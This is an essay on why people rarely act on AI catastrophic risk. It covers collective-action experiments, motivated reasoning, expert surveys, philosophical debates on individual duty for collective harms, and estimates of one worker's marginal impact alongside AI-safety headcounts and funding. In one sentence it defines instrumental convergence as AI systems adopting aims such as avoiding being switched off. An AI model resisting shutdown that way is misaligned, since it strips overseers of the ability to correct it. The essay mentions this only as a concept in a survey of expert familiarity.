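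Experiments suggest that Olson was partly right. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they hadn't paid in; otherwise they risked losing it all. When the chance of loss was 90%, half of the ten groups reached the target. When it was 50%, one group did, and when it was 10%, none did.

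Keeping the money made sense when the chance of loss was 10%, because a fair share of the fund was €20 and the expected loss was much smaller. At 90%, every student was better off if the group succeeded. Half the groups still failed, though a strict reading of Olson wouldn't predict that the other half would succeed. The students were playing for pocket money and could see how much their group still needed, whereas nobody knows what the equivalent of €120 would be for AI. People who work on AI risk also often get a salary for it, which is the sort of private reward that Olson thought could overcome free riding.

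### Motivated reasoning

People sometimes judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it could affect someone whose job, savings or sense of worth depends on AI going well. Yoshua Bengio has said it affected him.

In an experiment published in 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed Americans a scientific statement about rising temperatures, along with a policy for dealing with them. 55% of Republicans agreed with the statement when the policy relied on the free market, compared with 22% when it relied on government regulation. The science was the same in both versions, so the unwelcome remedy seems to have made the problem less believable. Someone who suspects that believing in AI risk would mean leaving a good job might respond the same way.

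Still, motivated reasoning is hard to show in any particular disagreement. A person who already has grounds for thinking a source unreliable will reasonably discount its claims, and to an observer this looks much like wishful thinking. The same accusation can be made against people who have built careers on reducing AI risk, since they would have a lot to lose by concluding that the risk was small.

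*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, those in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. This pattern is hard to interpret because self-interest would produce it, but so would people choosing jobs that suit what they already believe. Industry respondents were also the least likely of the three groups to agree that safety work wastes time, which is not what self-interest would predict.

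### Not knowing the arguments

Field's own explanation is unfamiliarity. He asked the experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, and the least worried tended to know the fewest. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would adopt some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

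The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was fairly weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to knowledge rather than the reverse, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field surveyed safety researchers from a fellowship programme as well as people who had published machine-learning papers, so a small group who are both worried and well read could produce much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied.

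Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. He randomly assigned the experts one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reading for less than five minutes doesn't teach people much, and only 87 people got far enough to be measured afterwards. But if experts were calm mainly because they didn't know the arguments, a clear statement of those arguments should probably have made more difference.

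77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them were academics who worked on something else. Experts, like the public, agreed much more often than they changed their work.

### Reasonable grounds for doing something else

Many people have considered the argument for AI risk and found it unconvincing. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examined two widely read predictions of catastrophe and found that both depended on three steps, in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes far more intelligent than people, and has aims that are lethally wrong. Anyone who doubts one of those steps can doubt the conclusion, as several of Field's respondents did. One complained that the passage they had read simply extended the line on a graph, and another thought that corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing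 danger than AI destroying humanity.

Doubts that advanced AI is near have held up less well than doubts that it would turn on people. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. People who were unworried because they thought such AI was far away should probably reconsider, since employees of the leading AI companies say their companies believe automated AI research could be near. People who doubt that capable systems would turn on humans have less reason to reconsider, although they would still have to think about misuse.

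The public has doubts too. In Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment, participants thought extinction and similar outcomes were clearly less likely than present harms but would matter about as much if they happened. It is consistent to hold both views and concentrate on present harms.

Other problems may also be more urgent. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight priorities, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Its ranking varied more from person to person than any other item's. Answers also depended on the wording. When the question mentioned no other issue, 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority, and in the experiment about dividing resources, people slightly favoured reducing extinction risk. But caring for a sick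 parent or being unable to pay the rent is enough to explain why someone isn't thinking about AI, without any psychological bias.

Leaving the matter to specialists can be sensible too. Passengers who stay in their seats while a doctor treats someone on a plane are not bystanders in Latané and Darley's sense, because they know that help has arrived. Most people leave bridge safety and drinking water to specialists, and the public's view that governments and companies can do far more than citizens is consistent with this approach. It is a good excuse only if there are enough specialists and they are free to do the job. If 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand is roughly right, many people who rely on specialists may be overestimating how many there are.

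Finally, a worried person may not know what to do. The 2023 statement doesn't suggest anything a reader could do the next day. Having no way to start is a good answer to Hamming's question, but someone who has never spent an afternoon looking for one can't be sure that none exists.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The best-supported explanation is that people think other problems are more pressing and extinction is fairly unlikely. The evidence comes from polls, Coleman's surveys, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people answered questions directly about AI or extinction. Low perceived efficacy is the next best-supported explanation. It was measured directly and the pattern is clear, but the data come from one small American sample, and no one has connected them to what those people did.

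Schubert's finding that people focus on immediate deaths is the most carefully replicated result about extinction. It ranks third because it explains why people disagree with philosophers better than it explains why they fail to act. Free riding and the bystander effect come next, because both have good experimental support in other settings but almost none for AI. Free riding should probably rank above the bystander effect, because nobody can be excluded from the benefits of a safer world. The bystander evidence is harder to apply to AI, since it comes from situations like a student having six minutes to report smoke, while citizens have years to think about AI.

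The evidence for scope insensitivity is weaker than its fame suggests, because replications have failed and researchers disagree about survey design. The evidence that experts are calm because they don't know the arguments consists of a modest correlation and an experiment that found no clear effect. Motivated reasoning is real, but hardly anyone has found a way to measure how much of the disagreement about AI it accounts for. The finite pool of worry ranks last, because the pandemic was a fair test of it and worry about the climate did not shrink. A limit on attention is more plausible, and would rank near the top if someone showed that it applied to AI.

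Several of the explanations near the top describe judgments that could be correct. Telling someone they are biased won't change their mind if they believe, perhaps rightly, that the risk is small or that they can't affect it.

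## Is a person obliged to act on a risk that no one person can remove?

One citizen usually can't stop an AI catastrophe, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a good excuse for doing nothing about the risk. Most of their arguments concern famine, factory farming or climate change. These are collective harms, meaning that many people together produce or prevent them and no single person's act seems to matter.

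### The child in the pond

In November 1971, at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries had a duty to help them. His first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His second is that people ought to prevent bad things whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. If both premises are true, people ought to give to famine relief instead of buying clothes they don't need, and it is wrong of them not to.

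Singer denied that the presence of other people weakens this duty. Nobody at the pond could excuse themselves by pointing to others who were also doing nothing. He also rejected the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough for the refugees. The relief effort had received about £65 million of the £464 million needed to keep the refugees alive for a year. Most people were not going to give their £5, so a person who gave more would prevent more suffering.

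This is a good reply to anyone who is waiting for others to act, but it doesn't extend to AI risk. Singer's principle covers only what a person has the power to prevent, and people doubt that they have that power over a collective harm. The rescuer can save the child alone, and a few pounds buy some food whether or not anyone else gives, but a letter to a legislator about AI may achieve nothing unless thousands of other people write too.

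### Whether one act makes a difference

In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asked whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car on a Sunday just for fun, and found no defensible principle that makes it wrong. One drive isn't enough to cause climate change, and climate change will happen without it. He allowed that leaving the car at home may be morally better, but thought people's real obligation was to get governments to act. The same difficulty arises there because, as Julia Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, it is hard to believe that a government's decision will depend on one more signature or protester.

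In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people who reason this way make mistakes in moral arithmetic, such as ignoring very small chances. He used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, at a time when there were about 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of voting is the total benefit of the better candidate's victory multiplied by the chance of bringing it about. With these figures, it exceeds the burden of voting if the victory would benefit the average American by more than half that burden. An altruist can therefore have a good reason to vote even though the vote will almost certainly not change the result.

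Another mistake is to divide up the credit for a joint achievement. Parfit imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. If a fifth person is available, one of the five should go and save ten people elsewhere. But if there are only four, all should stay, even if one could save fifty people elsewhere. A rescuer who claimed a quarter of the credit would count staying as saving only 25 lives, so they would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners would die. So whether a person ought to join an effort depends on what would happen without them, including whether somebody else would step in.

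In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan used expected value to deal with collective harms more generally. He described a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold, so one customer in every 25 triggers an order and the other 24 have no effect. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm, so the expected harm of buying a chicken is the suffering of one chicken. In general, if *n* acts together do harm *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*, and a person should avoid the act if its benefits are smaller than that.

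The same reasoning applies to preventing a harm. Suppose a legislature will pass a law that prevents a million deaths only if it receives at least 1,000 letters. One person's letter saves a million people if exactly 999 others write, and otherwise it changes nothing. If the number of other writers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,999, the letter has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive, so for the price of a stamp it saves an expected 500 lives.

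### When people know something about the threshold

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) argued that this calculation goes wrong because it leaves out information people usually have. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning suggests that each buyer causes about one extra shirt to be printed on average. Anyone who has seen the sales figures knows that the true average is practically zero, because sales never get near 18,000. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as the meat that supermarkets throw out or sell for dog food. The same reasoning applies to a single vote in an election where one candidate has a safe lead.

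Suppose the letter writer has a forecast of how many other people will write, and it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, so it is usually within about 50 letters of the actual number.

| What the writer knows about other people's letters | Chance that this letter is decisive | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1,999 is equally likely | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| About 1,000 expected | 1 in 125 | 8,000 |
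| About 900 expected | 1 in 890 | 1,100 |
| About 700 expected | 1 in 7 billion | 0.0001 |

Budolfson is right that no general rule sets the chance at one in the number of people involved. It can be much lower, or much higher near a threshold. But the bottom row depends on trusting the forecast. Someone who expects about 700 letters, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the forecast is worthless and the top row applies, still has an expected benefit of five lives.

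Butchers and power companies have decades of sales figures. Nobody has comparable data for AI, such as a record of how many letters it takes to change how a company tests its models. Without such data, it is hard to be sure that one more act is useless or to estimate its value. It is also possible that no number of letters would be enough.

Nefsky objects to the expected-value approach even where the chance of harm is real. She compares Lavish, who drives her SUV along a scenic highway for fun most Sundays, with Green, who lives in a tiny apartment, rarely uses her car and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. A single trip by either could produce the same emissions and the same pleasure. If the expected-value calculation makes Lavish's trip wrong, it makes Green's wrong too, which Nefsky finds implausible given how little Green emits. If the chance of harm is too small to make Green's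 trip wrong, Lavish has done nothing wrong either, however often she drives.

Nefsky concludes that people have an "imperfect obligation" to refrain, often enough, from contributing to the harm. Lavish breaks this obligation and Green doesn't, even if no single drive is wrong. She accepts that someone already committed to maximising expected value may just act on that calculation. For everyone else, her approach fits catastrophic risk well, because a person could owe a reasonable amount of effort over a lifetime without having to attend any particular meeting or write any particular letter.

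### Judging people by what they do together

Parfit also suggested a way to avoid working out each person's chance. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts very wrongly, because each knowingly belongs to a group that does great harm. If that is right, a person can also have a duty to join a group that does great good, unless the group is already too large.

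Four years later he changed his mind about the explanation. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that there was never any need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He thought it was enough for a person to ask which act has the greatest expected goodness, given what they have reason to believe. If his later view is right, being part of a group gives an individual no extra reason to act, and the argument depends again on the chance that one person's act matters.

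Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, takes a position between these two. Suppose ten thousand people could each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man about a drop more. If a donor worries that their pint is useless to the rescue, it doesn't help to tell them that they would be taking part in a joint effort. If they only want to show solidarity, they could hold up a banner and keep the water. Nefsky thinks an act can make progress towards an outcome without deciding whether it happens, and that any duty to contribute has to start from this. By her standard, someone who posts about AI risk only to show which side they are on hasn't yet given a reason for posting.

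Her view would be useful for AI risk because some of the relevant effects, such as a shift in what researchers consider reckless, have no clear threshold like the number of votes needed to pass a bill. But the idea of helping without making a difference is hard to define, and a sceptic can fairly ask what the help consists of if the result would have been the same anyway.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

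Expected value causes the opposite problem when the stakes are very large. In his paper on existential risk, Bostrom assumed that 10^16 human lives could still be lived on Earth. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. By this reasoning, a person with an extremely small chance of preventing extinction should drop almost anything else to try.

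Many philosophers think something has gone wrong by this point. Bostrom himself helped make the problem famous with a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is telling the truth makes the deal look worthwhile. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even a tiny chance of a big enough prize is better than any certain good.

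One remedy is to treat chances below some cut-off as zero. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this more recently. But small chances add up. Parfit gave the example of a nuclear reactor with many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If engineers ignored every chance of that size, there would be a disaster fairly soon.

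Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of handling small chances of very large prizes has a drawback. Suppose a person can repeatedly swap one gamble for another that is very slightly less likely to succeed but has a far larger prize. Each swap looks sensible. But if each one reduces the remaining chance by a thousandth, someone who began with a guaranteed reward has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting anything after 10,000 swaps. A person who refuses to go that far must at some step turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a minute increase in risk. The only other possibility is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

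Some arguments for working on AI risk don't need a tiny probability of this kind. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or 10% don't consider disaster a remote possibility, though they may be relying on a remote chance that they personally would prevent it. They also don't need to count people who don't exist yet. About eight billion people are alive now, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all of them saves eight lives in expectation.

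The better objection is that the one-in-a-billion figure for AI is invented. It could just as well have been a thousand times smaller, or negative if the person's efforts backfired. Political scientists, by contrast, can use past election results to estimate the chance that one vote decides an election. A person can therefore reasonably vote because of that small chance and still refuse to rearrange their life around a figure with no such evidence behind it.

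### Duties that don't depend on the odds

The philosopher Hans Jonas based the duty on the power that technology gives people, rather than on a calculation. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he argued that older ethics had become inadequate because modern technology allowed people to damage the whole biosphere and the prospects of distant generations. He proposed a new rule, that people should act only in ways compatible with the "permanence of genuine human life". He also thought that people with such power had a duty to learn what its effects would be, although their ability to predict would always lag behind their ability to act.

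Jonas admitted that the rule is hard to justify. He saw nothing illogical in sacrificing the future for the present. He also thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness kept outweighing happiness, and that the ultimate basis for this "can only be metaphysical". He therefore states the duty clearly but gives readers who don't share his metaphysics little argument for it. In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he wrote that the rule applied to public policy and not to private conduct, because private acts don't have effects on that scale. So even on Jonas's view, most people's duty is to influence what their governments do.

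In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) took sweatshops as a starting point. Someone who buys a cheap shirt hasn't mistreated a garment worker, but the purchase is part of a system that leads to mistreatment. Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to help put it right. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking and doesn't single out culprits, and people can meet it only by acting with others.

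AI seems to fit this description, since its users' money and data help companies build the next generation of models. But Young was writing about injustices that had already happened to identifiable workers. A risk of catastrophe is an injustice only if it is wrong to impose that risk on people who haven't agreed to it, which is plausible but needs a separate argument. Her critics have also found it hard to say what counts as a connection. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) tries to clarify this, and notes that she meant a political responsibility, as distinct from a moral or legal one.

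In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young suggested that people consider how much power they have over the process and how much they gain from it. By those measures, an investor in an AI company would owe a good deal, while a student who uses a chatbot for homework would owe very little.

### How much a person can be asked to give up

Singer accepted that his principle is very demanding. He wrote that, given the state of the world, people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, apart from the rest they need to stay effective. Very few people do this, but he took that as a criticism of ordinary standards, not of his argument. Critics usually reply that if a theory implies that almost everybody is doing wrong almost all of the time, it is wrong about what people owe each other.

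Bernard Williams gave this complaint its best-known form in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research more eagerly, so a utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, meaning the bond between a person's actions and the convictions on which their life is built. In his view, it treats George's deepest commitment as one more preference to weigh against everyone else's.

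The objection is narrower than people sometimes suppose. It means that a violinist whose life is music doesn't have to retrain in AI policy just because retraining is expected to do more good. It is a much weaker excuse for someone who is indifferent to their present job, and no excuse for someone who won't spend an hour writing a letter. It can also justify an engineer's refusal to help build a system they think is dangerous, even if they could have made it slightly safer.

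In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf considered what life would be like for someone as morally good as possible. A person who spends every spare hour helping others has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Wolf wrote that nobody needs any one of these, but that a life without anything like them would be strangely barren, and she doubted that people should aspire to it. She didn't claim that the saint does anything wrong. Her argument is a good one against giving everything, but not against giving a lot more than most people give now.

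Liam Murphy proposed that, in fairness, people need only do what they would have to do if everyone did their share. This is close to the £5 argument that Singer rejected. For AI risk, this limit would require very little of each person, because a few hours of work or a few dollars from every adult in a rich country would far exceed the current effort. But if two children are drowning in the pond and the only other bystander walks away, the limit would allow a person who has pulled out one child to leave the second. Hardly anyone believes that, at least when the second rescue would be as easy as the first.

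### Helping and giving a career

A duty to do something about a catastrophic risk is different from a duty to devote one's career to it. The objection that one person won't make a difference is strongest for small acts, while the objection that the duty demands too much is strongest for careers. Writing a letter takes little effort, but it will probably have no effect. Forty years of skilled work has a better chance of achieving something, but a person may have to give up work they love, a good income or a home near their parents to do it.

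Singer offered a weaker version of his principle, in which people must prevent only very bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Muddy clothes aren't morally significant, but a vocation probably is, and so are promises to a spouse or children. Someone who accepts the weaker version could owe time and money and still have no duty to change jobs. The full-time work he described follows from the stronger version, in which a sacrifice is an excuse only if it is comparable to the harm.

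Even if beneficence, the general duty to do good, requires people to help, it doesn't follow that they must help with AI. Time spent on AI policy can't also go to fighting malaria or visiting a lonely neighbour, and Singer's own example was famine. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is small, or doubts that anyone knows how to reduce it, can meet a demanding standard of beneficence without working on it. A duty to help becomes a duty to work on AI only if the person also believes that they would do the most good there, or that they have a particular connection to the problem.

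### Whether builders owe more than bystanders

The people who build advanced AI have that connection. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, and the law in most countries reflects this. If the risk is real, a researcher who designs a dangerous system and an executive who decides to release it have the stricter duty not to endanger others, whereas a bystander has at most a duty to help. The arguments for a duty to act also support expecting more of builders. They have a great deal of power over the outcome and profit from it, which matters on Young's view, and they can foresee more than outsiders can, which matters on Jonas's. For Singer it makes no difference who caused a danger, but builders are often best able to prevent it.

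People who build dangerous systems usually defend themselves by saying that someone else would have built the same thing. Parfit described two men who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. On the view Parfit adopted in 1988, whether each man acted wrongly depends on what he had reason to believe at the time. By that standard, a builder has an excuse only if they had good grounds for thinking that an equally dangerous system would have appeared just as soon without them. Being one of many people in a race doesn't by itself provide those grounds.

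How much an employee owes depends on what they do and what they believe. A chief executive owes more than someone who runs the payroll. An engineer who thinks the danger is serious and carries on regardless owes some kind of explanation, which could be that their work makes the system safer. A truck driver who is just as worried doesn't have to explain why they drive a truck. An engineer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible may be mistaken, but isn't in the same position as one who thinks it is serious.

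### Which duties hold on most views

Almost none of these disputes undermine the duty not to add carelessly to the risk. Sinnott-Armstrong's doubts are about acts too small to do harm by themselves, whereas releasing a dangerous AI system can do harm by itself.

Most views also support a duty to help for people who could do a lot with little sacrifice, such as a legislator who could call a hearing or a security expert who could spend a week checking a company's tests. Their situation is fairly close to the pond case, and neither Williams nor Wolf objects to rescuing the child. This conclusion depends on the risk being serious and on the hearing or the week of checking reducing it.

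The case is weaker for ordinary citizens, but it still supports something like Nefsky's imperfect obligation. In practice, that might mean learning enough to judge whether they can do anything useful, giving the issue some weight when voting, and doing a reasonable amount over the years. Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion when he tells people to press their governments. A citizen could fairly decline to help after finding good evidence that their help would be superfluous or that another problem needed it more.

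The argument that a person has a duty to devote their career to a risk depends on several disputed premises. The risk has to be large, and the person's work has to reduce it enough to do more good than their work on anything else would. People must also be obliged to give up things they care deeply about for the sake of strangers. Some versions add that tiny chances count in full, or that people not yet born do. A thoughtful person can reject any of these premises, and most moral philosophers reject at least one. Someone who accepts them all has a strong reason to consider changing jobs, but still needs to know how much one more worker would add.

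## How much difference can one more person make?

Nobody can directly measure how much one more worker would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Career advisers and grantmakers estimate it by looking separately at the problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, also called solvability, is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people work on the problem now and how little money goes to it.

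80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the idea to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped 80,000 Hours to develop it. When people judge the three parts informally, they can easily count the same advantage twice. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula that gives tractability a mathematical meaning, and 80,000 Hours now defines each part as a ratio:

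- Scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person, because the percentages cancel. Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, so each 1% solved saves 10,000. Suppose also that 1% more effort would solve another 0.1% of the problem. If 500 people already work on it, one more adds 0.2% to the effort and would save 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 200 lives.

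### Why crowding matters

Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the easiest valuable work first, leaving harder work for those who join later. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt compared this to gold mining, where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones need heavy machinery. He thought the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st would. If every worker achieved the same amount, an extra person would be as useful in a field of 300,000 as in one of 3,000.

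The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. If going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 cuts a risk by one percentage point, the next point takes another 2,000 workers, and the one after that another 4,000.

Cotton-Barratt gives some evidence for this in fields with many different problems. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that major scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. US approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern, though this may not be only because the easy discoveries ran out. The rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new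 ones.

AI safety is a young field, so its returns may grow more like the square root of its size than the logarithm. If so, the value of an extra person would fall to a tenth of what it was if the field grew a hundredfold. With logarithmic returns, it would fall to a hundredth.

### A worked example

Suppose *N* people work on a risk, and doubling that number would cut the risk by one percentage point, or 0.01. With logarithmic returns, growing from *N* to *M* workers cuts the risk by 0.01 × log₂(*M*/*N*). One more person then cuts it by about 0.01/(*N* ln 2), the slope of that curve at *N*, or about 0.014/*N*. This is more than 0.01/*N*, the average effect per person added in the doubling, because the first people to join find easier work than the last.

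With 3,000 workers, one more person cuts the risk by about 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 208,000. With 300,000 workers, the reduction is 1 in 21 million. The table shows the results under different assumptions. The last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive and the extra person works as long as everyone else does.

| Workers | Effect of doubling the workforce | Cut in risk from one more person | Expected lives saved |
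|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 208,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,100 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 76,000 | 105,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 690,000 | 12,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 21 million | 380 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 2.1 million | 3,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.038 percentage points | 1 in 5.5 million | 1,500 |

The effect of doubling the workforce is the least certain number here, because nobody has measured it. It depends partly on the initial size of the risk. 80,000 Hours reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38%. If doubling the workforce removed a tenth of the risk the forecasters estimated, it would cut the risk by 0.038 percentage points, as in the table's last row.

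The estimate of a tenth may be too high. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources for a problem might reduce its damage by 10–100% if progress is easy, but by only another 1% if progress is slow. If progress on AI safety is slow, every figure based on a tenth should be divided by ten.

Even the smallest figure in the table comes to hundreds of lives, which most people would consider an extraordinary achievement for one career, but it is that large mainly because the calculation multiplies a guess by eight billion. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on such absolute estimates and uses its scores only to compare problems. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when the scores imply at least a hundredfold difference. The difference between 3,000 and 300,000 workers is exactly a hundredfold,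 but the difference between 3,000 and 10,000 is too small to show which problem is better to work on.

The formula also doesn't show how much society should spend on a problem in total. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes a problem's absolute priority, the total effort it deserves, from its marginal priority, the value of adding a little more effort. Climate change could deserve far more workers than AI risk and still be a worse choice for the next person if it already had most of the workers it needed.

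### How many people work on AI safety

The lowest figure in the table, 1,100, is from a 2025 count that 80,000 Hours cites. It is the total estimated staff at more than 100 organisations, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and so misses many academics, among others. It could also be too high in places, since some of the listed organisations spend much of their time on other questions about AI.

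80,000 Hours estimates a few thousand, which allows for the people the count missed. Its *The case for prioritising AI risks* sets an upper limit of 10,000 people working full-time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. These figures differ mainly because the sources define the work differently. There seems to be no thorough count for 2026, and the field has probably grown.

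On any of these estimates, far more people build AI than try to make it safe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI in March 2026. It trained software to recognise such jobs in advertisements, then applied the same definition to a database of employee profiles. If there are 3,000 safety workers worldwide, that is about 170 US developers for each of them. But the 519,000 include people who adapt existing models for ordinary businesses, so the ratio would be lower if it counted only people building the most capable systems.

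Other causes also employ more people. The Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000–4,000 staff, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

### How much money the field has

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, $352 million of which came in August.

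Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its entries add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and grants between funders can be counted twice. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams or most of what governments spend.

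The next table compares these totals with philanthropy for other causes, using figures from *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours.

| Cause | Philanthropic money a year | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (2024) | $6–10 billion | Todd |
| AI safety (expected in 2026) | $1.85 billion | Manifund |
| Pandemic prevention | $1 billion | Todd |
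| AI safety (2025) | $0.57 billion | Manifund |
| Ending factory farming | $0.4 billion | Todd |

By this measure, AI safety is still more neglected than climate change, but it is probably now less neglected than pandemic prevention and has several times the resources of the campaign against factory farming. The gap with climate change is much wider if one counts all climate finance, which Todd puts at about $1.6 trillion a year. But a comparable figure for AI would have to include everything companies spend on making their products reliable, and nobody knows how much of that spending reduces the risk of catastrophe.

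If returns to money are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves a little less than a third of what it would have achieved in 2025. An extra person may not have lost value in the same way. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and someone who can run a project is more useful when there is money to pay for it. Coefficient Giving has an interest in saying this because it wants to recruit people, but it is also spending its own money on the assumption that it is true.

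Funding could grow much further. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away nearly $40 billion annually. Only part of it would go to AI safety, but even a small part could exceed what the field receives now.

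### Whether someone else would have done the job

The formula gives the effect of adding one person to the workforce, but someone who takes a job may add less than one person, because the employer might otherwise have hired somebody else. This is called replaceability. The encyclopaedia entry *80,000 Hours* describes the simple version, in which a job's impact is the additional good that results from taking it, rather than all the good done in it.

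Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in a safety job and Ben, the runner-up, would do 8. On a simple count, Ana adds only 2 units by accepting. The philosopher William MacAskill used this kind of reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that some people would do more good by taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, and giving away much of their salary. If they declined, someone else would probably do the job but would be unlikely to donate as much.

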